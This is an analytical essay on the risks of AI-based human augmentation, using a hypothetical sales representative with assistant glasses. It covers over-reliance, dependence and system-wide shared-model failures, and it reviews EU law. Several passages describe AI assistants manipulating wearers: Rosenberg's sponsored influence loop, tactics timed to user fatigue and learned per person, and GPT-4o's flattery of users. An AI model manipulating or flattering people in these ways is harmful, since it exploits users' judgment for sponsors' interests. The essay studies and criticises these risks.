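# Manipulation and Over-Reliance as System-Level Risks of Human Augmentation

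## What human augmentation is, and what its critics mean by a dark side

Human augmentation is the use of technology, today mostly AI, to extend what people can sense, do and think. Glasses with a camera, a microphone, a small display and an AI assistant, for example, can do some of each. Suppose a travelling sales representative wears a pair all day. On the train, the glasses caption a colleague whose voice she cannot make out over the noise. Outside the station, they show her the way. When a client approaches, they display his name and what they discussed in March, and after the meeting they draft her follow-up letter. In the evening, they suggest a place to eat. She gets more done, including some things she could not have done without help.

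Several things could go wrong. The assistant may mistake the client for his brother, and she may greet him by the wrong name because she stopped checking months ago. The service may go down while she is in a city she has visited thirty times but never learned to get around. The restaurant may have paid to be suggested that evening, at an hour when the glasses have learned she is tired and agrees to things, and this would not be a malfunction. A fault in her pair is a device-level risk, which engineers can find and fix. But if half the country's sales force wears the same model, one outage strands them all, and inspecting her pair would not reveal this system-level risk.

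### What counts as augmentation

Raisamo, Rakkolainen and colleagues (2019) found no agreed definition of human augmentation, so in *Human augmentation* they defined it as an interdisciplinary field that works on "enhancing sensing, action and/or cognitive abilities of a human". They divide it into three branches. Augmented senses include vibrating devices that describe the surroundings to a blind person. Augmented action includes exoskeletons, powered frames that let a worker lift heavier goods with less strain on the lower back. Augmented cognition includes lifelogs, running records of images and events that help a person with dementia recall the day. In 2019 researchers mostly used "augmented cognition" more narrowly, for a loop in which sensors read a user's brain activity or eye movements, software infers how overloaded the user is, and the display adapts. Today cognitive augmentation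 mostly means an assistant that helps with memory, reasoning, writing and decisions, which the paper describes as a future possibility, a "personal digital butler".

*15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research* (Villa and El Ali, 2026) gives a newer, broader definition. It describes a field that seeks to improve or expand "baseline human functioning" by restoring or extending capabilities, and it adds emotional and social capabilities to the list. The technology must improve the human's performance, so a device that only improves the room does not qualify. According to a view gaining acceptance in the field, the technology must also act as the user's subordinate and not take full control of the task.

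The idea of the machine as subordinate to the person goes back to the field's founding texts. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, imagined people setting the goals and judging the results while computers did the routine work in between. He had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up or plotting graphs. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, treated a trained person and their tools, language and methods as a single system, and wanted to redesign all of it. Dependence did not trouble Licklider, whose model of symbiosis was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. They cannot do without each other, and he called their partnership thriving.

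Licklider did want to avoid automation, in which a machine takes over a task instead of helping a person do it. He had seen large computer-centred systems in which the remaining operators mainly did what engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". The same glasses can augment a sales representative by drafting a letter that she rewrites, or automate part of her job by answering the client's mail by themselves. Cases in between are harder to classify. Li, Withana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Human*, ask whether an exoskeleton that moves before its wearer intends to is assisting or taking control. The same question arises when someone approves every draft unread. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people interact with language models, makes the general point that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI's output does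 not by itself give a person control over what that output does.

Medical and genetic enhancement are also borderline cases. Raisamo and colleagues exclude surgery and chemical stimulants from human augmentation because neither involves interaction with digital technology, and they place genetic engineering in the wider field of "human enhancement". But Villa and El Ali count implants and brain-computer interfaces as augmentation, so the boundary is unclear. The public seems to care more about purpose than method. In a 2018 survey that Raisamo and colleagues cite, 95 per cent of respondents supported physical technologies that restore an ability, while fewer than 35 per cent supported interventions meant purely as an upgrade.

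Philosophers also distinguish between enhancing a person and giving them a tool. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which produces the right answer without improving the user's arithmetic. They use "intellectual augmentation" as a broad term for both. Much of the critics' case starts from tools like the calculator, because people who lose the tool also lose the ability it gave them.

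### Over-reliance, dependence and deskilling

Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its abilities justify, so identifying it requires knowing how good the system is as well as how much people use it. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 specialists, commented that because generative AI is nearly accurate, people lose their suspicion over time and end up trusting it for everything, although it can still make very large errors. This explanation of over-reliance is one person's opinion, but it is plausible, and it implies that a system that is usually right may be harder to supervise than a poor one.

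Dependence is a state in which losing the system would leave a person or an institution unable to do what it needs to do. It often accompanies over-reliance, but either can occur without the other. If the glasses pick the correct turning 999 times in 1,000, which is better than the sales representative ever managed with a map, she is not over-relying on them by following their directions. But if she still does not know her way around any of the cities she works in after three years, she is dependent on the glasses, and an outage on a morning with four appointments would leave her stranded. A physician who accepts a wrong drug dose from a general assistant, when a reliable reference book is on the shelf, has over-relied on the assistant but is not dependent on it, because the physician could give it up tomorrow. A more accurate assistant would solve the physician's problem, whereas more accurate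 glasses would give the sales representative even less reason to learn the streets.

Catalogues of AI risk tend to blur this distinction. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of risks from AI, has an entry on users who trust or rely on AI systems "beyond their actual capabilities", which can lead to emotional or material dependence. Read strictly, that entry covers the physician but not the sales representative. The Delphi study drops the condition about capabilities but keeps the heading "Overreliance", so reasonable reliance can fall under it too. When an expert rates "over-reliance" as a serious risk, it is therefore not obvious which of the two problems they mean.

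Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a system does the work that would exercise it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks from human-like AI, cites an analogy by Khamassi and colleagues between language models and turn-by-turn directions. The directions take over part of a driver's navigation, and regular use of language models may similarly reduce practice in writing and reasoning. Whether less practice causes lasting loss, and for whom, is an open empirical question according to the overview. Deskilling is only one of several causes of dependence. A paralysed person who walks in an exoskeleton depends on it without having lost any skill to it. A company can become dependent on a system by dismissing the staff who knew the manual procedure, even if they all still remember it.

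### Persuasion, manipulation and dark patterns

Persuasion offers a person reasons to weigh, while manipulation bypasses or exploits the person's judgment. If the glasses mention that a restaurant is cheap and close by, the wearer can consider that and decline. If they delay the suggestion until she is too tired to consider it, they manipulate her, even if everything in the suggestion is true.

Many cases are less clear. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that learn a person's routines, emotional states and vulnerabilities, proposes four criteria for separating support from manipulation: whether the influence is transparent, whether the user endorses it, whether it is reversible, and whose interests it serves. The paid restaurant suggestion does badly on most of these, though she can still leave the restaurant. But suppose she has asked the glasses to keep her off cigarettes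 by whatever trick works. Although the tricks bypass her judgment when she is tempted, she chose them, can switch them off and benefits from them, and most people would call that help. The four criteria therefore do not define manipulation, and a designer has to decide which takes priority when they conflict. The philosopher Michael Klenk, cited in *When History Overrides Intent*, argues that designers need a specified boundary between influence and manipulation to guide them.

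Erler and Müller point out that a company could program an AI advisor to nudge users towards its own interests or those of its business partners. They suggest certifying AI advisors, as is done for human ones, and requiring them to justify each recommendation in detail. These justifications would help protect users from bad reasons, but would do less to protect them from good reasons timed to influence them.

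A dark pattern is a design feature that steers users against their own interests, such as a subscription that takes one tap to start but a long telephone call to cancel. It does not require AI or knowledge of the individual, because every customer meets the same obstacle. Some dark patterns manipulate users, for example with a false countdown clock, while others only tire them out.

Users may not notice any of this because their sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's own actions, can diverge from their actual control. In the interviews behind *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), many users felt that AI had made them more capable; one American described the help with data analysis as a "bright light of relief". Many of these people also feared dependence and cognitive atrophy, but did not plan to change how they used AI. The researchers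 had recruited people who already used AI deeply in daily life, so the interviews cannot show how common either feeling is. They do show that the benefit is real to the people who report it, and any criticism of augmentation must account for that.

### A loose label and the fields behind it

Writers use "the dark side of augmentation" for quite different complaints, and the phrase has no founding text. Liu, Ens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding The Design of (Un)Fortunate Superpowers Through A Flytrap-Inspired Hand Augmentation*, use "dark side" for the discomfort and distrust that a device may cause when it opens the wearer's hand at a moment the wearer did not choose. Duus and Cooray, in *How we discovered the dark side of wearable fitness trackers*, apply the phrase to wristbands, and their idea of a bodily extension is broad enough to include aspirin. Others make much the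 same criticism without using the phrase.

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the discipline that builds most of these devices, usually worry about the individual user's control, privacy and sense of self. Raisamo and colleagues warn that whoever creates an augmented sensory experience controls what the user sees or hears, and that subtle manipulation could be impossible to detect. They nevertheless expect guidelines, standards, laws and better design to overcome most of the ethical problems. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of how the discipline treats the self, finds recurring concerns about over-reliance, "moral passivity" and emotional dependence on an AI that is always available.

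Ethicists also point to pressure from other people. Erler and Müller describe a headband that reads pupils' brain activity and reports their attention levels to teachers. Some Chinese schools have tried it, although critics doubt its measurements. The pupils are hardly choosing the device for themselves. Management researchers ask how employers should divide work between people and machines; Benyayer and Zhong (2024), in *Beyond automation*, call the balance between augmentation and automation a major challenge for business and society. Researchers on AI risk look at whole organisations and societies. *The AI risk repository* includes the possibility that organisations hand over control to AI to stay competitive, and an expert in the Delphi study described over-reliance as silent, self-reinforcing and extremely difficult to reverse "once institutionalized".

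How much of this reaches the people who build augmentation devices? Their main meeting is the Augmented Humans conference, and Villa and El Ali analysed its output from 2010 to 2025. They used software that groups papers by similarity of content, and five topics emerged from 735 papers:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Haptics (touch feedback) | 116 | 15.8% |
| Wearable interaction and sensing | 114 | 15.5% |
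| Vision and eye tracking | 84 | 11.4% |
| Embodied interaction | 76 | 10.3% |
| Sports and motion | 53 | 7.2% |

Ethics is not among the five clusters, but that does not mean the conference ignores it. The software required at least 25 papers to form a cluster, so a smaller body of ethical work could not have formed its own, and a paper on haptics that discusses consent would still count as haptics. Villa and El Ali do not count ethics papers, but they mention ethical and societal analyses among the subjects presented. In a separate set of papers from a sister conference that ran from 2020 to 2022, a quarter fell under "conceptual frameworks", which included philosophical reflection.

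The subject also came up in Li and colleagues' proposal for a half-day workshop at the 2025 conference. The workshop was planned for 20 to 25 people and included an hour in which three groups would discuss control over AI, misuse and regulation. Of the proposal's five sample questions, one is about ethical dilemmas and none mentions misuse or regulation. The others cover topics such as robotic limbs and the best uses of touch feedback.

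Villa and El Ali themselves want the field to give more thought to unequal access, and to control, responsibility and dependence as AI enters its devices. Their criticism of its methods may matter more. Many of the conference's papers rely on custom-built hardware and short user evaluations, and Villa and El Ali call for long-term studies outside the laboratory. A skill takes months or years to fade, so a short trial will miss the loss even if researchers are looking for it.

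## How a risk to the whole system differs from a risk in one device

The most obvious dangers of augmentation come from a single device that breaks, hurts its wearer or gets hacked. KTN's *Security and Ethics of Human Augmentation workshop* (2022) lists many of them. KTN, a British innovation network, held the workshop in November 2021 with defence and national security partners. It asked experts to imagine 2030, with brain-computer interfaces on the National Health Service, a virtual world with mass appeal and augmented soldiers in combat. Participants worried that an induction hob could interfere with a pacemaker, that an implanted hearing aid could pick up sounds from other devices, and that an attacker could reach an implant through Bluetooth. These are opinions from a half-day meeting, but an engineer could test each one on the device itself.

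Manipulation can also start with a fault in one device. In *Augmentation Nation*, a policy brief on military enhancement, Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025) warn that an enemy who hacked a soldier's augmented-reality display or brain implant could alter what the soldier perceives. They expect designers to respond with encryption and a quick way to disconnect. Their example of a mechanical failure is an exoskeleton whose battery dies mid-mission, which may leave its wearer worse off than a soldier who trained to carry the load unaided.

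A device can also fail its user because its maker stops supporting it. The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant with 60 electrodes that sits on the retina of people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease. It gave them crude black-and-white vision. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* mentions a patient who could see the stripes of a crosswalk again. Individual implants sometimes failed. The radio programme Science Friday reported that Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when it beeped and shut down as she was changing trains in the New York subway.

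Second Sight's decline then affected everyone with the implant. According to *Orphan medical devices*, the company stopped production in 2019 and shrank drastically in March 2020, leaving some 300 to 350 patients without maintenance or software updates. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* reports that financial trouble nearly wiped out the company. Limited support resumed in 2023, with replacement parts from the remaining stock. *Orphan medical devices* calls the patients' situation a hold-up problem, because the company could end the relationship but its patients could not easily do so. Regulators in Europe and the United States had approved the implant without securing support for its users.

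Doctors see milder versions of this. In *How physician relationships with neurotechnology companies impact clinical practice*, six of the physicians interviewed (46 per cent) reported bad experiences with device companies that lost staff, closed or ended support. A review of 734 articles, described in *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, found only seven relevant to the abandonment of neurological devices. The reviewers then convened a group that agreed on a definition of abandonment, which includes failing to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of a device's labelled lifetime.

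Abandonment was mostly a device-level risk in the Argus II case. Each patient would have been in the same trouble if she had been the only one, and anyone who examined a single implant together with its supplier's finances and promises could have seen the danger. The maker left partly because it had too few customers. A remedy could also apply to the product itself, and KTN's participants wanted regulators to require a plan for protecting users if a company goes bust. But the patients all lost support together because they shared a maker, and with a million users instead of 350, that loss would have affected other people too.

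### Shared components

Four features mark a risk as system-level: many devices share a component, the technology influences many people in the same direction, it harms people who do not use it, or users adapt to it in ways that make it hard to stop using. A risk can have several of these features, and none of them requires a malfunction.

Suppose that a million people wear assistant glasses and that each pair has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the number of failures per day has a mean of 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the mean, is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. If instead all the glasses run on one AI model, which each day either works for everyone or, with the same 0.1 per cent probability, fails for everyone, the mean is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is 1,000,000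 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 31,600.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given wearer's glasses fail today | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mean failures per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 32 | about 31,600 |
| An ordinary day | 900 to 1,100 failures | no failures |
| The worst day in about a thousand | roughly 1,100 failures | 1,000,000 failures |

A common-mode failure is a fault that hits many users at once because they share a component. An engineer who tested one pair of glasses for years would measure the same reliability whether pairs failed independently or all at once. The difference appears only when someone has to deal with failures across all users. If the failures are independent, a stock of 1,100 loan pairs is enough on nearly every day. If the glasses share a model and it fails, the loan pairs are useless because they run on the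 same model.

Even partial sharing can make the number of failures much less predictable. If the failures of any two pairs of glasses have a correlation of only 0.01, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always fail together, the standard deviation of the number of failures rises a hundredfold, to about 3,160. The general formula for the standard deviation is √(Np(1−p)[1+(N−1)ρ]), where N is the number of users, p the chance of failure and ρ the correlation. When N is large, even a small ρ greatly increases the result. Such connections are easy to overlook, since a dozen competing brands of glasses may all use the same model or cloud provider. KTN's participants identified a similar risk in healthcare, where an attacker who swamped the health service's computers could also stop the brain-computer interfaces that need them.

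There is still a good case for sharing a model. One well-funded model may fail less often than a thousand amateur ones, and one repair fixes it for everybody. If sharing cut the daily chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the average number of wearers losing service would fall from 1,000 to 100 a day, but all million would lose it together about once in 27 years. Whether sharing is better overall depends on whether a million simultaneous failures do more harm than a million scattered ones. They probably do not when the glasses are used for restaurant recommendations, but they do when ambulance crews can no longer navigate without the glasses, because no other crew can step in.

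### Influence in one direction

Small influences on many people add up to a larger total shift when they all push in the same direction. Suppose AI assistants nudge 10,000 people by one point each on some scale, such as support for a new bypass, and each nudge goes up or down at random. Most of the nudges cancel out, and the net shift is typically about 100 points (the standard deviation is √10,000 = 100). If one system nudges everyone the same way, the net shift is 10,000 points.

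A slight bias in the direction of the nudges can add up to a large shift across a population. If 10,000 people are each nudged by one point, 51 per cent of them up and 49 per cent down, the expected net shift is 200 points, twice what chance typically produces. For a million people, the same bias gives 20,000 points, against about 1,000 from chance. Even a wearer who noticed her own one-point shift could not tell whether it was part of a trend.

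Different nudges can steer people towards the same choice. The glasses might offer a tired sales representative a discount and show her colleague that a friend liked the place, and both would end up in the same restaurant chain. This can happen without anyone planning it. An influence loop, which measures reactions and adjusts, could drift towards whatever sells, just as OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users although OpenAI did not intend it to.

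Nudges in random directions may wrong each person just as much as nudges in a common direction, since a system that exploits the tiredness of 10,000 people has manipulated all of them even if the effects cancel out. A common direction adds a collective result, such as a bypass being built or a restaurant closing. The common direction can also be good, as when every pair of glasses reminds its wearer to look before crossing.

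Manipulating a few people can also harm many others. KTN's participants considered technology that could change how or what people think very sensitive for national security. Their examples included mass attacks, described as social media "injected directly into brain", and "changing the minds of commanders". An enemy would need only one device to manipulate a commander, and most of the people harmed would never have worn it.

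### Harm to non-users and the cost of leaving

A risk to the whole system can cause harm even when every device works. Suppose most sales representatives now have glasses that draft follow-up letters, so clients get used to receiving one within the hour. A representative without glasses, who writes good letters by the next morning, starts to lose business, and inspecting other people's glasses would not help him. By contrast, if a worker's exoskeleton malfunctions and its arm hits a passer-by, the risk is in one device, even though the person harmed was not using it, because a better arm would have prevented the injury.

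KTN's participants expected pressure of this kind in the armed forces. In one of their three scenarios, some troops felt pressured to accept augmentation to keep up, while others felt left behind. Participants also said that employers or peers might push intelligence analysts to enhance their thinking, and compared this with the use of cocaine to keep going in some high-pressure jobs. Raisamo and colleagues give a milder example from education, in which better memory could help a student prepare for an exam but still be bad for the community.

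The pressure could turn into an arms race between states. Davis and colleagues suggest that rivals might answer augmented American soldiers with weapons that disable exoskeletons or jam brain-computer interfaces. Allies' unaugmented troops may also be unable to keep up with the flow of information among augmented units. Davis and colleagues still expect well-managed augmentation to improve military readiness on balance, and they want the United States to invest more in it. Restraint is harder to argue for because a country that holds back may still be harmed by other countries' use of the technology.

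Adaptation can then make the technology hard to give up. In her first year with the glasses, the sales representative could have stopped wearing them with little inconvenience. By her third, her employer has given her twice as many clients because the glasses save her hours of work, and the office has closed the telephone desk that used to look up names and addresses. If she stopped wearing the glasses now, she would lose her job. Davis and colleagues imagine a similar change in the army, where soldiers who carry more and sleep less could deploy with fewer support units. They warn separately of "brittle dependencies", and this change could create such a dependency, because a soldier whose exoskeleton fails cannot simply go back to working as before once the support units have gone.

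The patients with an Argus II also found it hard to give up their device, but their difficulty came from surgery and would have been the same if nobody else had an implant. The sales representative's difficulty grows as more people adopt glasses. KTN's participants wanted developers to make augmentation reversible wherever possible. This is sound advice for implants, but it helps less with glasses, which are easy to take off but may still be impossible to work without.

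### Whether the whole risk is only the sum of its parts

Adding up the risks of individual devices gives the right average for the whole system. In the illustration above, both arrangements average 1,000 failures a day, and a patient insurer with unlimited funds could treat them alike if a failure did each wearer the same harm however many others it affected. A sceptic might go further and argue that system-level risk is only device-level risk added up, since every harm falls on some person and a million people whose glasses fail at once suffer a million ordinary failures. On that view, assessing the risk in one device is enough to assess the risk in all of them.

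The spread around the average depends on whether devices fail together. The variance of a total (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the devices' own variances plus the covariances, which measure how far any two devices tend to fail together. A million devices have a million variances but about a trillion covariances. When failures are independent, all the covariances are zero and the variance of the total is 999. When the devices share one model, it is about 999 million. The devices' own variances still contribute only 999 of that, and the rest comes from the covariances, which can't be measured by testing a single device.

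The sceptic can rightly answer that a careful sum would include the covariances. But calculating them requires studying the connections between devices, which leaves little to disagree about. The sum would also have to include people who own no device, and be redone as people adapt. For example, a failed pair of glasses harms the sales representative more in her third year than in her first, although the glasses have not changed.

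The objection is right that a large risk is not automatically a system-level one. If heavy frames give a million wearers a sore neck, that is a public health problem, but lighter frames would solve it. Still, individual effects can be serious when simply added together. KTN's participants pointed out that an impact can be small for the individual and huge for society, and compared it with environmental impacts in the debate on climate change. The 10,000 nudges in the same direction also add up, because none of them cancels another. An assessor who examines products one at a time and ignores effects below some threshold would approve every one of them.

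### Where existing lists put these risks

Lists of the ethical problems of augmentation rarely separate risks in one device cleanly from risks to the whole system. Raisamo and colleagues come close by separating problems for individual users from problems for society. They list privacy, social manipulation, autonomy and side effects, and accessibility as problems for individual users. They list two problems for society: safety and balance, which includes surveillance and oppression, and an unpredictable future, which includes unemployment.

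Raisamo and colleagues list social manipulation as a risk to both individuals and society. For individuals, the worry is that a company controls what its users see or hear. At the level of society, governments could use augmentation for social control, and technology companies could try to influence elections, laws, buying habits or worldviews. Raisamo and colleagues predict that people will receive augmented information filtered to suit their own bubble, as they already do on social media, and that the effects could go far beyond those of today's advertising.

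Manipulation is both an individual and a societal risk, but listing it twice does little to explain how the individual problem becomes the societal one. Part of the answer is that many people are pushed in the same direction. A company that shifted every user slightly towards one party could change an election without doing much to any single user. Filter bubbles point to a different possibility, in which people move apart and the average hardly changes. A measure of the net shift would miss that, so "the same direction" has to mean a pattern that someone or something imposes on a population, including division.

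Accessibility is also hard to classify. Raisamo and colleagues list it under individual users but call universal access the most studied societal issue in the field. It is a design problem when an elderly person cannot operate a smart hearing aid, and a societal problem if only the rich can afford a better memory. Raisamo and colleagues are fairly hopeful about unequal access, because people had the same fear about smartphones, which poor people now use too. For privacy, they point to the EU's data protection law. Neither example addresses a case in which a million people all have the device, have all consented to its use of their data, and all receive the same slanted information.

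*The AI risk repository* covers far more risks, 1,725 from 74 documents, but it does not sort them by level either. One of its two classifications sorts them by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. The other sorts them into seven domains of harm with 24 subdomains. Over-reliance and loss of human agency come under human-computer interaction. Influence at scale and targeted manipulation come under malicious actors and misuse, so there is no obvious place for the influence a lawful company has when its popular assistant slightly favours its sponsors.

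Some of the repository's subdomains are about whole systems. One covers the centralisation of power, and another covers risks from many interacting AI agents, including failures that cascade from one agent to the next. Only 7 per cent of the documents discuss these multi-agent risks. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. It is a good checklist, but a company that checked its own product against all 24 subdomains could still miss that its competitors use the same model.

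### What European law covers

Under medical-device law, each product is assessed individually. The Argus II implant reached European patients in 2011 with CE marking, which indicates that a product meets the applicable requirements. It reached American patients in 2013 under a humanitarian exemption that required only a probable benefit. In both places, the main concern was whether the implant was good enough for the patients receiving it. As *Orphan medical devices* shows, the assessment left a gap even for a single product, because neither set of rules guaranteed continued support.

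The EU's 2024 AI Act is also partly product law. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under that definition, the risk from one pair of glasses is the same whether it fails independently or at the same time as other pairs. A regulator could apply the definition to the outage as a whole, but would first have to recognize the outage as something to assess.

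Most of the Act's demands on products fall on "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed that category. According to its recitals, AI intended only for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience does not have a safety function. That describes most of what the sales representative's glasses do. A component still counts as a safety component if its failure endangers health or safety, so a system that guides a blind person across a road might qualify. A legal note on Mondaq describes a political deal in May 2026 to exempt machinery from direct application of the Act, so the status of workplace exoskeletons may depend on machinery law. Medical devices got a more limited mechanism for reducing overlap.

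The Act also bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, starting with harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban on manipulation covers marketing or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if these techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate.

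The glasses that wait until their wearer is tired before suggesting a restaurant that pays for the recommendation might meet most of these conditions, but one overpriced dinner is hardly significant harm. A regulator could try to argue that 10,000 such dinners are, because the Act's wording covers groups as well as individuals, and harm to people other than the person manipulated. How far authorities may add up small losses is a question of interpretation. The ban works best against severe manipulation of identifiable victims.

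The Act has a separate concept of systemic risk for the largest AI models. It covers risks specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, that significantly affect the EU market or society, and that can spread at scale through the products built on those models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The model's provider must then assess and reduce these risks. This concept is much closer to system-level risk, because thousands of products may use the same model.

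The voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. That definition covers both slanted information shown on millions of smart glasses and an attack on one commander's implant, although the Act exempts purely military systems.

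The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates on which the different parts apply:

| Rule | What it examines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical-device rules | One product and its intended use | In force |
| AI Act ban on harmful manipulation | An AI system's techniques and the resulting harm | In force since February 2025 |
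| AI Act rules on systemic risk | A general-purpose model and its effects at scale | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice | Four named systemic risks, including harmful manipulation | Voluntary |
| AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | One AI system inside a product | Due in August 2028 |

The Commission presents the Code as a practical way to comply, but a company that follows it does not get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with an official standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

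European AI law therefore addresses manipulation both in single systems and at scale. It covers dependence much less. Dependence is not among the Code's four named risks, though providers must also look for others. Half the country could also come to rely on a model with ordinary capabilities without that model posing a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The Act counts disruption to critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is irreversible, so an outage that disabled the glasses for an afternoon might not count unless it led to some other serious harm. Financial law goes further, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to assess the danger of relying too heavily on one technology supplier. An employer who gives the whole sales force the same glasses has no such duty under that law.

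## The argument that augmentation opens people to manipulation

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) models how a wearable assistant could steer its wearer. Louis Rosenberg is a computer scientist who criticises the industry from inside. VentureBeat's *Louis Rosenberg, Unanimous A.I* credits him with the first functional augmented-reality system, some thirty years ago, and lists him as founder and chief executive of Unanimous AI. He argues from an engineering analogy and imagined cases and did not run an experiment, so the model's reliability depends on its premises.

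### From a tool to a prosthetic

In an essay for the study *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Rosenberg (2026) calls body-worn AI a "prosthetic". Like a tool, it takes in what the wearer does, but it also influences her by whispering advice or flashing directions before her eyes, and her response becomes its next input. He thinks this makes it unlike a bicycle, which increases a rider's speed but leaves the steering to her. Because influence runs both ways, he argues, nobody can easily tell whether the wearer, the assistant or the company behind it is in control.

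To show what a company could do with such a device, Rosenberg borrows the thermostat from control theory, the engineering of systems that correct themselves. A householder sets a target temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and a controller switches the heater on or off to keep the room near the target. In the analogy, the wearer is the house. The target is an "influence objective" that a sponsor has paid for, such as getting her into a particular shop. Cameras, microphones and eye-trackers are the thermometer. The controller is an AI model that chooses what she sees and hears, and it runs an influence loop with four steps:

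1. Try to influence the wearer.
2. Detect her reaction.
3. Adjust the tactics to that reaction.
4. Repeat until the objective is met as well as it can be.

In Rosenberg's main example, a man in a coffeehouse is thinking of buying a car. While he looks away, his glasses add a photorealistic couple at the next table, who chat for a while and then start praising a car they have bought. The glasses track his gaze, pupils and breathing. If he perks up when the couple mention the engine, they say more about performance, and if the sound system bores him, they drop it. He never learns that a sponsor paid for the conversation. This version needs glasses that can make simulated people look real, which is far more than the small display in a sales representative's pair can do. But an assistant that only talks could adjust its pitch to his reactions in the same way through an earbud.

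The four steps are not sinister in themselves. The sales representative follows them with her own clients when she makes a pitch, watches their faces and changes the subject if they look bored. If a buyer cares about engines, telling him more about the engine gives him a reason he can weigh. The coffeehouse scene is manipulative because the glasses hide who is speaking and why. But the loop keeps whatever works, whether it is an honest reason or a trick.

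Rosenberg lists seven asymmetries between assistant and wearer that could make the assistant more dangerous than a good saleswoman. Three of them feed directly into the loop. The assistant may start with a profile of the wearer's tastes, politics and habits, while she knows nothing about it. It can read her emotions from her face and voice, while its own expressions are fabricated. It can also remember which tactics worked on her, even if it appears as a different character each time and she thinks she is starting afresh. A fourth asymmetry, authority, could make every tactic work better, because people may defer to an assistant they believe is cleverer than they are.

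The other three are the assistant's greater information, strategic skill and intelligence. They matter too, but they are less new than Rosenberg suggests, since patients and small investors have always dealt with people who know more than they do. An assistant could, however, keep a record of every user's hesitations for ten years, which no stockbroker could do for every client.

### What the loop gains by learning

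Suppose the glasses can suggest a restaurant to the sales representative in four ways. Offering a discount works on her in 2 per cent of attempts, mentioning that a friend liked the place in 3 per cent, warning that only two tables are left in 4 per cent, and waiting until she is tired in 8 per cent. Glasses that choose a tactic at random succeed in (2 + 3 + 4 + 8) / 4 = 4.25 per cent of attempts. A loop that learns which tactic works best on her approaches 8 per cent, nearly double. If all four tactics worked equally often, learning would not raise the success rate.

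People must also differ in what sways them. If tiredness worked best on everybody, an ordinary advertiser could discover this from a trial on a few thousand customers and reach 8 per cent without tracking anyone's pupils. But suppose the population divides into four equal groups, each with a different best tactic, and the other success rates are shuffled so that every tactic averages 4.25 per cent overall. Then no mass campaign can do better than 4.25 per cent, while individual loops can still approach 8. With a million wearers and one attempt on each, that is nearly 80,000 successes instead of 42,500. Rosenberg's popular version of the argument, VentureBeat's *What if the real risk of AI isn't deepfakes — but daily whispers?*, compares social-media advertising to buckshot and adaptive conversation to heat-seeking missiles. The comparison holds only to the extent that people differ in this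 way, which he does not measure.

Learning about one person from her purchases alone would also be slow. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 550 attempts with each of two tactics to distinguish a success rate of 8 per cent from one of 4 per cent. At three restaurant suggestions a day, that would take about a year. An algorithm can start to favour the better tactic long before the difference is statistically clear, but Rosenberg's asymmetries matter most here. A profile provides a good first guess, memory preserves what the system has learned, and a glance or a sigh provides information even when she buys nothing.

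Even the best tactic in this example fails 92 times in 100, but the glasses can repeat the attempt. If they try once a day for 30 days, and each attempt is independent, the chance that she gives in at least once is about 73 per cent with random tactics and 92 per cent with the best one. A single success is enough for a one-off objective, such as a signature on a car lease. Most of the danger in this case comes from wearing the device all day, and the learning adds to it.

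### Manipulation without a manipulator

In Rosenberg's examples, a sponsor wants something from the wearer. But a company can also build an influence loop by accident if it trains an assistant to earn good ratings or to keep people talking.

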